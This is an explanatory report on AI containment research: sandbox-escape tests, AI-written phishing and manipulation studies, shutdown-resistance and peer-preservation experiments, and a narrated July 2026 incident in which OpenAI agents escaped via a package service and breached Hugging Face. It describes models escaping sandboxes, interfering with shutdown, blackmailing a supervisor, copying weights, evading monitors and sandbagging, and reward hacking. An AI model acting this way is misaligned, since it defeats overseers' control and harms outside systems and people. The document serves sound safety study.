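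Siren separates three kinds of behaviour: reaching or trying to reach outside the sandbox, using something found there, and using it without reasonable grounds to think this was allowed, which Anthropic calls misaligned use. Misaligned use occurred in 25.8% of scenarios for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and 0.6% to 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. These newer models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios.

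The rate of misaligned use, which has fallen sharply, matters most for judging the model's conduct. Engineers responsible for the sandbox have more reason to worry about the higher rate, because an agent that escapes with harmless intentions has still found a vulnerability.

In controlled tests that Anthropic reported when it launched Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, the model was also less inclined to escape, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026). Anthropic has not established why the newer models behave better, but its researchers think training on examples of respecting boundaries may have helped. Some of the remaining behaviour seems to come from unclear instructions. When the researchers told models the sandbox's type and limits, and told them to stop and report if they lacked a permission, attempts to reach outside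 fell by 68% to 96%. They fell further, to about 2% or less, for the newest models. Adding a way to report holes in the sandbox and an automatic check on each action before it ran reduced misaligned use to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the five other models.

杨 also reported Anthropic's warning that these rates are not probabilities for real use, and that the measures do not replace a properly configured and updated sandbox. The scenarios are unusually tempting, which should raise the rates, but a real agent may work much longer than a test lasts and have many more chances to find a gap.

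OpenAI likewise found in its own evaluations that GPT-6 Astra respected security boundaries and stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra is also a far more capable attacker. If both developers are right, the newer models are less likely to attempt an unauthorised escape but more likely to succeed if they try.

Low rates of escape without instruction are also harder to trust when a model may know that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's separate audit of Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Readings of the model's internal activity suggested that in 43% of the audit's transcripts it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Such awareness could make a model more cautious, or more careless if it thinks that nothing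 real is at stake, and cheema criticised Anthropic for estimating neither the direction nor the size of the effect. This is less of a problem in tests that tell a model to escape, because a successful escape proves the ability whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

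## Experiments on how well AI deceives people by message

The escape tests measured whether a model can get past software. Most of the evidence on whether a model could escape by deceiving people comes from phishing studies, in which researchers have a language model write deceptive emails, send them to people and count how many click the link. These studies mostly concern spear phishing, which is tailored to a particular person. Tailoring used to take a skilled person's time, but language models can now do it with little human effort.

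### The 2024 experiment

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to 101 volunteers, mostly students and others connected with universities. The volunteers had agreed to join a study but expected marketing emails, and learned about the phishing only afterwards. The researchers thought this deception was necessary because a warning would have made people suspicious.

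Researchers randomly divided volunteers into four groups of about 25 and sent each group a different type of email. An ordinary scam email got clicks from 12% of its group, and an email written by human experts got clicks from 54%. Emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself also got clicks from 54%, and AI emails with some human help got clicks from 56%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the AI emails, using public information that GPT-4o had collected.

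The AI matched the experts' click rate, but it wrote a separate email for each person and had much more information about them, while the experts wrote one email for their whole group. So the experiment doesn't show that the AI could write as well as an expert with the same information. The groups were also so small that one click changed the rate by about four percentage points.

Heiding and colleagues estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable for an attacker who writes to many people and recovers the cost of building the system. That matters a great deal for crime but less for containment, because an AI trying to escape may need to deceive only one person with the right permissions.

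*Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier experiment with 112 participants, found that 30% to 44% of recipients clicked on GPT-4's emails, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote using a method based on the psychology of deception. The gap later narrowed partly because the experts' email in the later experiment did worse than the human emails in this one.

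A journal published the 101-person experiment in February 2026 as *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026). The article reports the same click rates for the same models, so it contains no evidence about 2026 models.

### Larger and later studies

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of personalised AI phishing so far, and its result was less alarming. It was carried out with a German university that regularly sends its staff simulated phishing as training. Of the university's 7,741 employees, 3,310 were sent an email personalised by AI, and 10.0% of them clicked. The click rate for generic emails was 3.7% when an AI wrote them and 4.1% when a person did. A senior researcher also wrote personalised emails to 100 employees, spending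 seven minutes on each, and 24.2% of those who received one clicked.

In this study, the human and the AI worked from the same information, and the human did more than twice as well. But the AI was a set of small models that could run on a single graphics processor. Czybik and colleagues chose them partly for privacy and partly because a secretive attacker might also use such models. In a small trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles of the recipients than the small models did. Each personalised email cost about three cents.

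Czybik and colleagues concluded that personalisation almost triples the click rate. This estimate is probably too high, because most of the generic emails went to employees with no public information about them, who seem to click less. In three small control groups of employees who did have public information, 5.6% to 7.6% clicked the generic email written by AI and 3.3% to 6.1% clicked the one written by a human. Compared with those groups, personalisation raised the click rate by roughly 50% to 100%.

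Unlike the participants in the volunteer experiments, the employees in this study did not individually consent and could not opt out, although the university's staff council approved the training. The university had warned them that simulated phishing was coming, which probably reduced clicks. It also let the emails through its spam filter, but this made little difference, since the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it.

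Phishing from inside an organisation is closer to what a contained agent might attempt, because an agent working on a company's systems may have access to an internal account. Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, simulated this kind of phishing at an American university with about 9,000 workers. The AI-written emails were as effective as those written by professional communications staff, and in some cases more effective.

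Commercial data suggest that AI has since overtaken people at phishing. SecurityWeek reported that, according to Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, AI emails were 31% less effective than human testers' emails in 2023 and 24% more effective by March 2025. Hoxhunt benefits when customers worry about AI phishing, so its figures warrant more caution than academic ones.

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested newer models on 108 older volunteers in California. They sent 268 emails, and 12 volunteers (11%) clicked. Eight of the clicks came from 91 emails by Meta's model, three from 83 by Grok and one from 22 by Claude, while 73 emails by DeepSeek and GPT models got none. These numbers are too small to rank the models. The study also had no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that AI phishing can work on older people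 but not that it works better than phishing written by humans.

Two studies from 2026 asked people for their opinion of an email instead of tracking what they did. In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 180 working adults in the United States each judged about eight emails that they knew to be fake. GPT-4o wrote the emails using four levels of information about the person's work. With each step up in information, the odds that someone said they would click rose by 28%, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest. Ratings of how convincing the emails were rose by only 2.4 points out of 100 per step. Wrong or vague details made people more suspicious, which limits what an attacker gains by adding more detail.

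Participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found AI-written emails less suspicious than real phishing emails from a public collection. The comparison somewhat favours the AI, because such collections consist mostly of emails that somebody has already recognised as phishing.

### From a click to a password

Clicking a link is usually only the first step towards giving an attacker access. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns at an American university between 2016 and 2020, covering 19,341 employees. On average, 12.47% of recipients clicked and 5.62% reported the email, but only 2.99% entered a password in the campaigns that recorded this. The campaigns predate AI-written phishing, and a more convincing email might well get more of the people who click to enter a password.

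If the same rates held at a company with 1,000 employees, one email to everybody would yield about 30 passwords and 56 reports to the security team. An attacker may need only one password, but an AI that emailed the whole staff would very likely be detected. Writing to one well-chosen person would attract less attention but would be much less likely to succeed. A stolen password is also not enough to open an account that requires a second, phishing-resistant proof of identity.

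Hydari and colleagues also found that people who had clicked in one campaign clicked in the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. They attributed most of this gap to lasting differences between employees. This gives some support to Babcock and colleagues' 2017 proposal that a laboratory screen the few people who deal directly with a contained AI.

### Conversations instead of single emails

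An AI that works with people for weeks can influence them in more ways than it could with one email. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment on romance-baiting, a fraud in which the scammer builds a relationship before asking for money. Volunteers who had signed up for a study of online relationships exchanged messages with two partners for seven days. One was a person, and the other was an AI system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o and instructed to deny being an AI. The conversations were platonic, and the volunteers learned about the AI afterwards.

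On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% and the human 18%, or about ten and four of the 22 people who finished. The volunteers also reported significantly more emotional trust in the AI, and several praised it as a good listener.

The two partners recommended different apps, so some of the gap may have come from the apps themselves. The human partners had six hours of training and took part as one of their work duties, while real scammers have months of practice. The volunteers also engaged far more with the AI, sending it 70% to 80% of their messages. The experiment is good evidence that an AI can pass as a person for a week and then get a small favour from people who have no professional duty to refuse.

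Google DeepMind ran much larger studies with an AI that did not pretend to be human. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The participants discussed public policy, finance or health with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. In one version the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, and in another they told it not to deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards instead.

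The model changed both what people believed and what they did, including whether they committed money. Its influence varied by country and subject, and King (2026) reported in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that it was weakest on health. Akbulut and colleagues also found that the number of manipulative tactics the model used did not consistently predict its success. A monitor that counts such tactics could therefore miss the conversations that influence people most.

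### What developers now measure

Developers disagree about whether to treat persuasion as a severe risk that needs its own tests. OpenAI stopped treating it that way in April 2025. OpenAI's recent models had by then reached the "medium" level for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

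The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when a user asks it to help commit fraud. This result measures the model's willingness to help a fraudster and gives little evidence of how well it would deceive someone if it tried.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists harmful manipulation among the abilities the company tracks for misuse, alongside hacking and weapons. A separate part on misalignment covers stealth and a model's awareness of its own situation. The main worry about manipulation is therefore that a person will use the model against other people. King said that Google DeepMind would next study how the ability to act as an agent affects manipulation.

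Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on running influence campaigns, according to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card. The test used a version of the model with less training against causing harm, on a simulated social media platform with moderators and opponents. Such a test can show whether a model can organise a campaign, but not whether real people would believe it.

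### Why deceiving a developer is different

In all the experiments on people, researchers chose the target and told the model what to achieve. The experiments therefore measured what a model can do for someone who misuses it. They provide almost no evidence of whether a model would deceive people on its own initiative, as one deceived strangers in AISI's test of July 2026.

The targets also knew much less than a developer would. People who received the phishing emails had no reason to think that an AI had written them, and the volunteers in the romance-baiting study believed that both partners were human. Staff who supervise a model know that it is an AI. Unlike the gatekeepers in Yudkowsky's games, they can also read the record of its actions, check its claims against other evidence and run the same situation again to see whether its account changes.

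Google DeepMind's studies come closer to the case of a sandboxed AI trying to deceive its guard, because the participants knew they were talking to an AI, though not what goal it had. But the participants were members of the public who had come to learn about a subject. People whose job is to guard a sandbox have much more reason to be suspicious, and none of the experiments tested them.

A developer's advantages also disappear if the model writes to an employee under somebody else's name. That employee is in the same position as the university workers whom Bethany and colleagues tested, and may not think to check the model's records. An agent could know more about its target than those emails showed, since it may have read the company's code and internal messages. Even an honest-looking request under the agent's own name has an advantage over phishing, because employees expect an agent to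 ask for permissions and, as Anthropic found with Claude Code, usually grant them.

Inspection is also becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that it was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. The testers had told the model to deceive, as in the phishing studies, but the target here was the developer's own monitoring.

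## Experiments on whether models resist being switched off

Theorists argued for years about whether an AI would resist being switched off. Since 2025, researchers have tested this on language models.

### From goals to self-preservation

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that an AI does not have to value its own existence to resist shutdown. It only needs a goal that it cannot reach once somebody has turned it off. Bostrom's broader claim, called instrumental convergence, is that certain intermediate aims improve an agent's chances for a wide range of final goals and situations. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the argument in three steps:

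1. For a wide range of goals and situations, an agent has a better chance of reaching its goal if it survives.
2. Agents with those goals are therefore likely to try to survive.
3. They are therefore likely to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad objects to the move from the first step to the second. An agent may have several goals, one of which may be to respect what people want. Survival could help it finish its work but conflict with a request to stop, and the argument does not establish which goal would take priority. He also doubts that the argument supports fears of an existential catastrophe, since a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals an agent might have. This objection matters less for containment, because operators also need to stop agents that do lesser harm, such as damaging somebody's servers.

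In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley put the argument into mathematical form. Suppose somebody will press an agent's shutdown button with probability *g* if the agent leaves it alone, and the agent can lower this probability to *f* or raise it to *h*. Thornley assumed that the agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and cares only about what follows, not about tampering with the button itself. Such an agent will reliably choose *f* if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, because *f* gives that outcome its highest available probability, 1 − *f*, and it will choose *h* if it prefers what it expects to follow a press.

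Thorstad answers with the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog would rather eat it, but prefers to drop it once its owner has asked. An agent might similarly prefer to keep working unless someone asks it to stop. It would obey the request, but it might still have a reason to prevent anyone from making one.

Thornley's result also covers an agent that prefers to be switched off. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) proposed building such an agent. It would not resist shutdown, but it might manipulate people into switching it off, a problem Goldstein did not consider very serious.

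### Palisade's maths problems

The best-known experiments come from Palisade Research, which also ran the self-replication tests. In *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave each model a set of simple maths problems and told it partway through that its computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs.

The researchers then explicitly told the models to allow the shutdown. Three OpenAI models still interfered in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never interfered, with or without the instruction.

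Critics objected that the models had received conflicting orders, since they could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. Palisade therefore tried several clearer instructions, the strongest of which gave the shutdown priority over every other instruction. These reduced the interference but did not eliminate it. Codex-mini, an OpenAI programming model, interfered in 47% of runs after being told to allow the shutdown even if it had not finished. Palisade could not explain why the models interfered more often when the instruction came from the developer instead of the user, even though OpenAI trains its models to give developers priority.

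Palisade also looked for signs of self-preservation. When it warned the models that they would "never run again" after a shutdown, all of them interfered substantially more often, though Palisade cautioned that they probably recognised such an unlikely warning as fiction. When asked afterwards why they had interfered, the models often said they needed to complete the task. These explanations are weak evidence because the models sometimes misreported their own instructions.

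A later version of the study covered 13 models. According to Thorstad, the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs without an instruction to comply. Adding one reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the instruction explicitly covered unfinished tasks, and in 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. Thorstad thinks the results for the other 12 models could well count as evidence against widespread resistance.

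### Were the instructions ambiguous?

Members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar test in 2025. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, explains Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance more simply, as confusion over which of its two instructions took priority. The team counted anything except an immediate move to allow the shutdown as non-compliance, a stricter standard than Palisade's, which counted successful interference. In 1,000 runs of each version of the test, Gemini complied 7% of the time with no advance instruction about shutdown and 84% of the time when told to allow it.

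The team then told the model that shutdown took precedence, and compliance rose to 100%. It stayed at 100% when they added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. The same wording eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini. In a control experiment, the shutdown came only after the models had submitted their answers, and all three complied every time.

The successful wording also explained how to comply. Gemini had sometimes done nothing because it interpreted inaction as the way to accept a shutdown, so some of its apparent disobedience was a misunderstanding. It was also often unclear to Gemini whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The team concluded that the test showed a risk of accidents from unclear instructions and gave little evidence of a model pursuing its own agenda, though it did not rule out a mild preference for survival.

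Palisade replied that resistance had persisted despite its efforts to clarify the instructions, so ambiguity "can't be the whole explanation", as CleanTechnica (2025) reported. Google DeepMind had tested Palisade's clearer instructions and confirmed that they worked less well than DeepMind's. Both groups nevertheless attribute much of the interference to a push to complete the task, and neither claims that the experiments revealed a general drive to survive. They still disagree about how reassuring it is to find a wording that works. An operator in a real emergency may not have written that wording in advance.

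A reader commenting on Schlatter and colleagues' report tested another explanation. Developers train reasoning models on many automatically graded problems, and the reader suspected that the models behave as if they were still being graded. The reader rewrote the instructions so that the model would earn points for shutting down once a shutdown notice arrived. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini then never avoided shutdown in 100 runs each, and codex-mini avoided it once. With an added warning much like Palisade's "never run again", the models avoided shutdown in 0% to 2% of runs. The reader had refined the wording on o4-mini and codex-mini, so the result for o3 is the most convincing.

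### Blackmail in a staged office

Thorstad describes a test from Anthropic's 2025 agentic misalignment study in which Claude 4 had access to fictional emails suggesting that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes a wider pattern of blackmail and espionage by models threatened with replacement.

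Blackmail of this kind is social engineering aimed at the person who controls the switch. But the researchers had put both a threat and a means of blackmail into the same small set of emails, so the experiment shows what a model may do in a contrived situation and little about how often such situations would arise. Schlatter and colleagues noted that Anthropic found more self-preservation when models wrote in their reasoning that they believed the situation was real, so play-acting is not an obvious explanation.

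Google DeepMind researchers challenged this kind of result in March 2026. According to Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, they found that blackmail and similar behaviour came largely from prompts that stressed how important it was to achieve the original goal. Without such language, the risk of a model scheming to preserve itself fell almost to zero. The researchers added that businesses almost never write such prompts.

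### Models that protected other models

In the Palisade tests, a model had to avoid shutdown to finish its task. Computer scientists at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses reversed this setup in a 2026 study. A model that did its task faithfully would cause another model to be shut down, so a drive to finish the task should have led it to let the shutdown happen.

Kahn reports that the team, led by Dawn Song, tested seven models in a fictional company, OpenBrain. Each model had to evaluate a second AI or manage the server that held its weights, and nothing in the instructions told it to protect the other AI. All seven models protected the other AI at significant rates. Some inflated a failing peer's score, disabled its shutdown or copied its weights to another server. Some also behaved more honestly when they thought people were watching. Gemini 3 Flash disabled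 the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly, calling the shutdown unethical and asking for an appeals process.

The models protected even colleagues with a record of uncooperative behaviour, though less strongly. Some models also treated their own shutdown differently when another AI was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials when it knew of a colleague and in 1% when it did not.

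Song said that her prompts did not stress the importance of completing the task. The supplement to the team's follow-up study, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, shows that the prompts did tell the models to keep working until they had finished. In the follow-up, the researchers tried removing this instruction, using real company names, and explicitly telling models not to interfere. Models still resisted "in defiance of user instructions", as the study's full title states.

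*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication by another group, tested five of the models. It confirmed that they favour colleagues, especially trusted ones, but did not confirm how strongly. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The Berkeley team also got results different from its published ones when it reran Gemini 3 Flash. Because the rates are this unstable, they are a poor guide to what a model will do in a company's own systems.

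To test whether the models were loyal to other AIs in particular, the researchers who ran the replication also replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. The four models tested protected the human about as much. That counts against "AI solidarity", which Fortune (2026) reported as one of the Berkeley team's suggested explanations, and fits better with the team's other suggestion, a general reluctance to harm others. Ambiguity is also a less convincing explanation here than in the Palisade tests, because when Kimi K2.5 copied a colleague's weights against instructions, it almost always acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning and justified the choice.

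### Models of late 2026

The broadest test of newer models is from October 2026. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents at work and observed what the model did next. The recordings came from two sets of benchmark tasks and a collection of real developers' sessions. The researchers tried six versions of the request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests across seven models. An agent could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its trusted operator.

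The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one benchmark, 3.6% on the other and 1.4% in the developers' sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each failed at most 0.3% of the time in all three settings. The failures include requests to postpone the shutdown and some responses in which the model agreed to stop but chose the wrong option.

Without the signature check, most models complied less often. The table gives results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. Its last column shows how often a model without the signature check obeyed a fake shutdown request planted in a file or database result.

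| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without check | Obeyed a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

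An agent that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage, so some reluctance to obey an unverified message is reasonable. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned requests but complied with every request it could check. But doubt does not explain every refusal, because in the developers' sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine.

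When models did not comply, the reasons they gave were mostly that the request might not be authentic or that their work was unfinished. On Terminal-Bench 2, 39% of non-compliant responses called the request suspicious and 22% put the task first. When one order to stop cited a nearly exhausted budget, Kimi K3 treated the order as a reason to work faster. Biyani and colleagues point out that their method cannot detect an agent that prevents its operator from making the request.

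Tests that give a model a chance to tamper with its shutdown can produce much higher rates of resistance. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that DeepSeek paid to assess DeepSeek V4 Pro, found that the model interfered with its shutdown in 40% of the relevant tests without added safeguards. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, adds that the researchers stressed these were scripted tests, not live use. In tests by Biyani and colleagues, the same model failed to comply at most 16% of the time on any set of tasks, even without the signature check, so no single figure describes how it responds to shutdown.

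An internal OpenAI model doing ordinary work as a research assistant read in a workplace chat that a system update would shut it down, according to IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026). It considered arranging its own restart but dropped the idea. Instead it saved handover notes, warned a researcher about the interruption and openly asked for a missing credential. It received the credential and used it to move itself to the new system. OpenAI's Marcus Williams did not consider this misaligned, but said that a model that prepares for shutdown could make other failures more serious.

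### Finishing a task or wishing to survive

The evidence that models sometimes interfere with shutdown in staged settings is strong, since several groups have observed it in models from different developers. The evidence that models generally want to survive is much weaker. Models accepted shutdown when they had finished their work, they followed clear instructions even when they expected to be replaced, and Gemini 3 Pro hardly ever protected itself when it knew of no peer model. The effect of Palisade's "never run again" warning is evidence for a wish to survive, but it nearly vanished when the instructions were rewritten.

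In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, a critic argued that a push to finish the task is what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, not an alternative to their argument. They never claimed that a machine would value survival for its own sake. The critic added that clear instructions may override the model's reasoning for now, but developers cannot anticipate every harmful step that would help with a task. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a model may recognise that shutdown would prevent a particular task without having learned to preserve itself in general. The experiments support only the researcher's narrower claim, which fits what investigators found about motives in the real incidents of 2026.

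Narrow resistance is still a problem for containment because operators usually need to stop an agent in the middle of a task. The Berkeley results add another problem, since an agent with no stake in its own survival may still protect another agent. Both are reasons to deny every model access to the shutdown controls.

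## The OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to do either. They reached the internet on July 8 and compromised Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. A security alert went off at OpenAI on July 19. Staff found the link to Hugging Face on July 20, and OpenAI made it public on July 21. OpenAI called the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorisation.

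### A test with one connection

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks that university researchers published in May 2026. Each task gives an agent a known vulnerability in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and asks the agent to turn it into a working attack. As in other capture-the-flag tests, the agent proves it succeeded by obtaining hidden data called the flag. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the best model in the original study, Claude Mythos Preview, solved 157 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they judged that the vulnerability was no use for an attack.

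OpenAI's agents rarely stopped. The AI evaluator METR and the safety group Redwood Research later examined their behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes about 95% of the agents involved to a single research model, which OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work in teams, according to its technical report of August 2026.

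OpenAI ran the test without cyber classifiers and gave the sandboxes no direct internet access. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a package service that fetches software components from the internet and keeps copies for internal use. Every agent in the test could reach Artifactory, which, as METR understood it, was not designed to keep users from seeing one another's activity. The sandboxes' isolation therefore depended on Artifactory, which ran outside them.

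### Two months of warnings

The agents had been misusing the package service since the spring. On May 8, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents it could not open. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to get the documents through the package service. Four days later, another agent needed a missing file and left a note in the service asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found such notes and began to answer them, which turned the service into a message board. They could write there without exploiting a vulnerability because OpenAI had given them all a shared credential with write access.

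By May 26, agents had reached the internet through a flaw that let them make the package service send requests on their behalf. Around that time, an internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. OpenAI has since conceded that it should have responded faster to some of these early signals.

On June 26, agents obtained administrator rights over the package service through a flaw in how it renewed credentials. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. The responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the service to exchange messages and reach other machines. The staff on call still advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The alarm was genuine and the responders had identified its cause, so this was not the weariness with false alarms that Babcock and colleagues had feared.

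The agents' traffic then brought the package service down on July 4. While investigating the outage, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that somebody had taken control of the service. They took it offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new work and blocked the routes they knew about. They reported the flaw to JFrog, the service's maker, on July 6, and hacking tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for this response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although its own responders had identified the board on June 27, ten days before the tests resumed.

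The repair also left the sandboxes able to reach a complicated program that was itself online. Rebuilding the service erased the old messages, but the research model had been in training while agents were using the board and the internet connection. Its agents started a new board on July 8.

### Out through the package service

Agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC on July 8, about three hours after the start of the earliest test runs that METR examined. On July 9, two agents gained full control of the virtual machines containing their sandboxes. One of them then tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent got around them through the package service, using a vulnerability that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about. Willison (2026) noted that JFrog's release notes later credited OpenAI with eight vulnerabilities.

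Over the following days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. OpenAI had meant them to work separately. The board let hundreds of agents use what one had discovered, and agents with time left could take over from those whose runs were ending. Roughly 700 of the 1,200 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Many of the credentials the agents used were already public. On July 10, an agent found 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset. These accounts had permission to upload data, which Hugging Face's servers process automatically. The agents exploited flaws in how those servers handled untrusted files, first to get internal credentials and then to run their own code. Within 13 hours of controlling a small part of one system, they had administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ran code on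 41 servers in all, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied some private data into public datasets.

According to OpenAI, the agents also used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services during the incident. They took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running without requiring a login, and used it as a base for further attacks. Modal confirmed that its own isolation had held, so the break-in did not spread to its other customers.

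Early on July 12, a large share of the attacking agents stopped at almost the same moment, including all 11 that METR ranked as the main coordinators. METR does not know why, but thinks an outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

Other agents kept attacking OpenAI's own research systems. In one supply-chain attack, they replaced a trusted component in the package service with their own version, though OpenAI found no sign that any other system had loaded it. On July 19, agents escaped from a container on OpenAI's network through a kernel vulnerability that was already public. The same day, a different internal model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to the package service. Activity on OpenAI's network set off the alert that day, almost a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

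### What Hugging Face saw

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, an AI system that sorts the company's security signals first detected the attack. By then, Hugging Face had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with its public models or datasets. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* says it had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its models were responsible.

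Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the records contained real attack commands. It then turned to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Hugging Face stressed that it was not arguing against safety measures, but the attacking models had not faced the same restrictions because OpenAI had switched off its filters for them.

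OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On July 20, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files OpenAI's agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it already had, which Willison (2026) picked out as his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the network name of OpenAI's package service, so the link would probably have emerged eventually even without the July 19 alert.

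When OpenAI disclosed the incident the next day, it described the more capable model as "pre-release", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A week later, OpenAI clarified that the model was a research prototype and that no model it planned to release soon had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

### Why the agents kept going

OpenAI's main explanation is reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the test setup, copied the original and received the reward. In another, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the website had no way to set it. The agent gave itself administrator rights over its environment,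 changed the time and was also rewarded.

OpenAI searched its records and found that this kind of probing increased during a training run that contributed to the research model. The search relied on hindsight and OpenAI published the trend for only one run, so the finding does not establish how much of the July behaviour came from training. But reinforcement learning would be expected to increase such probing if graders reward the result and miss how the agent got it.

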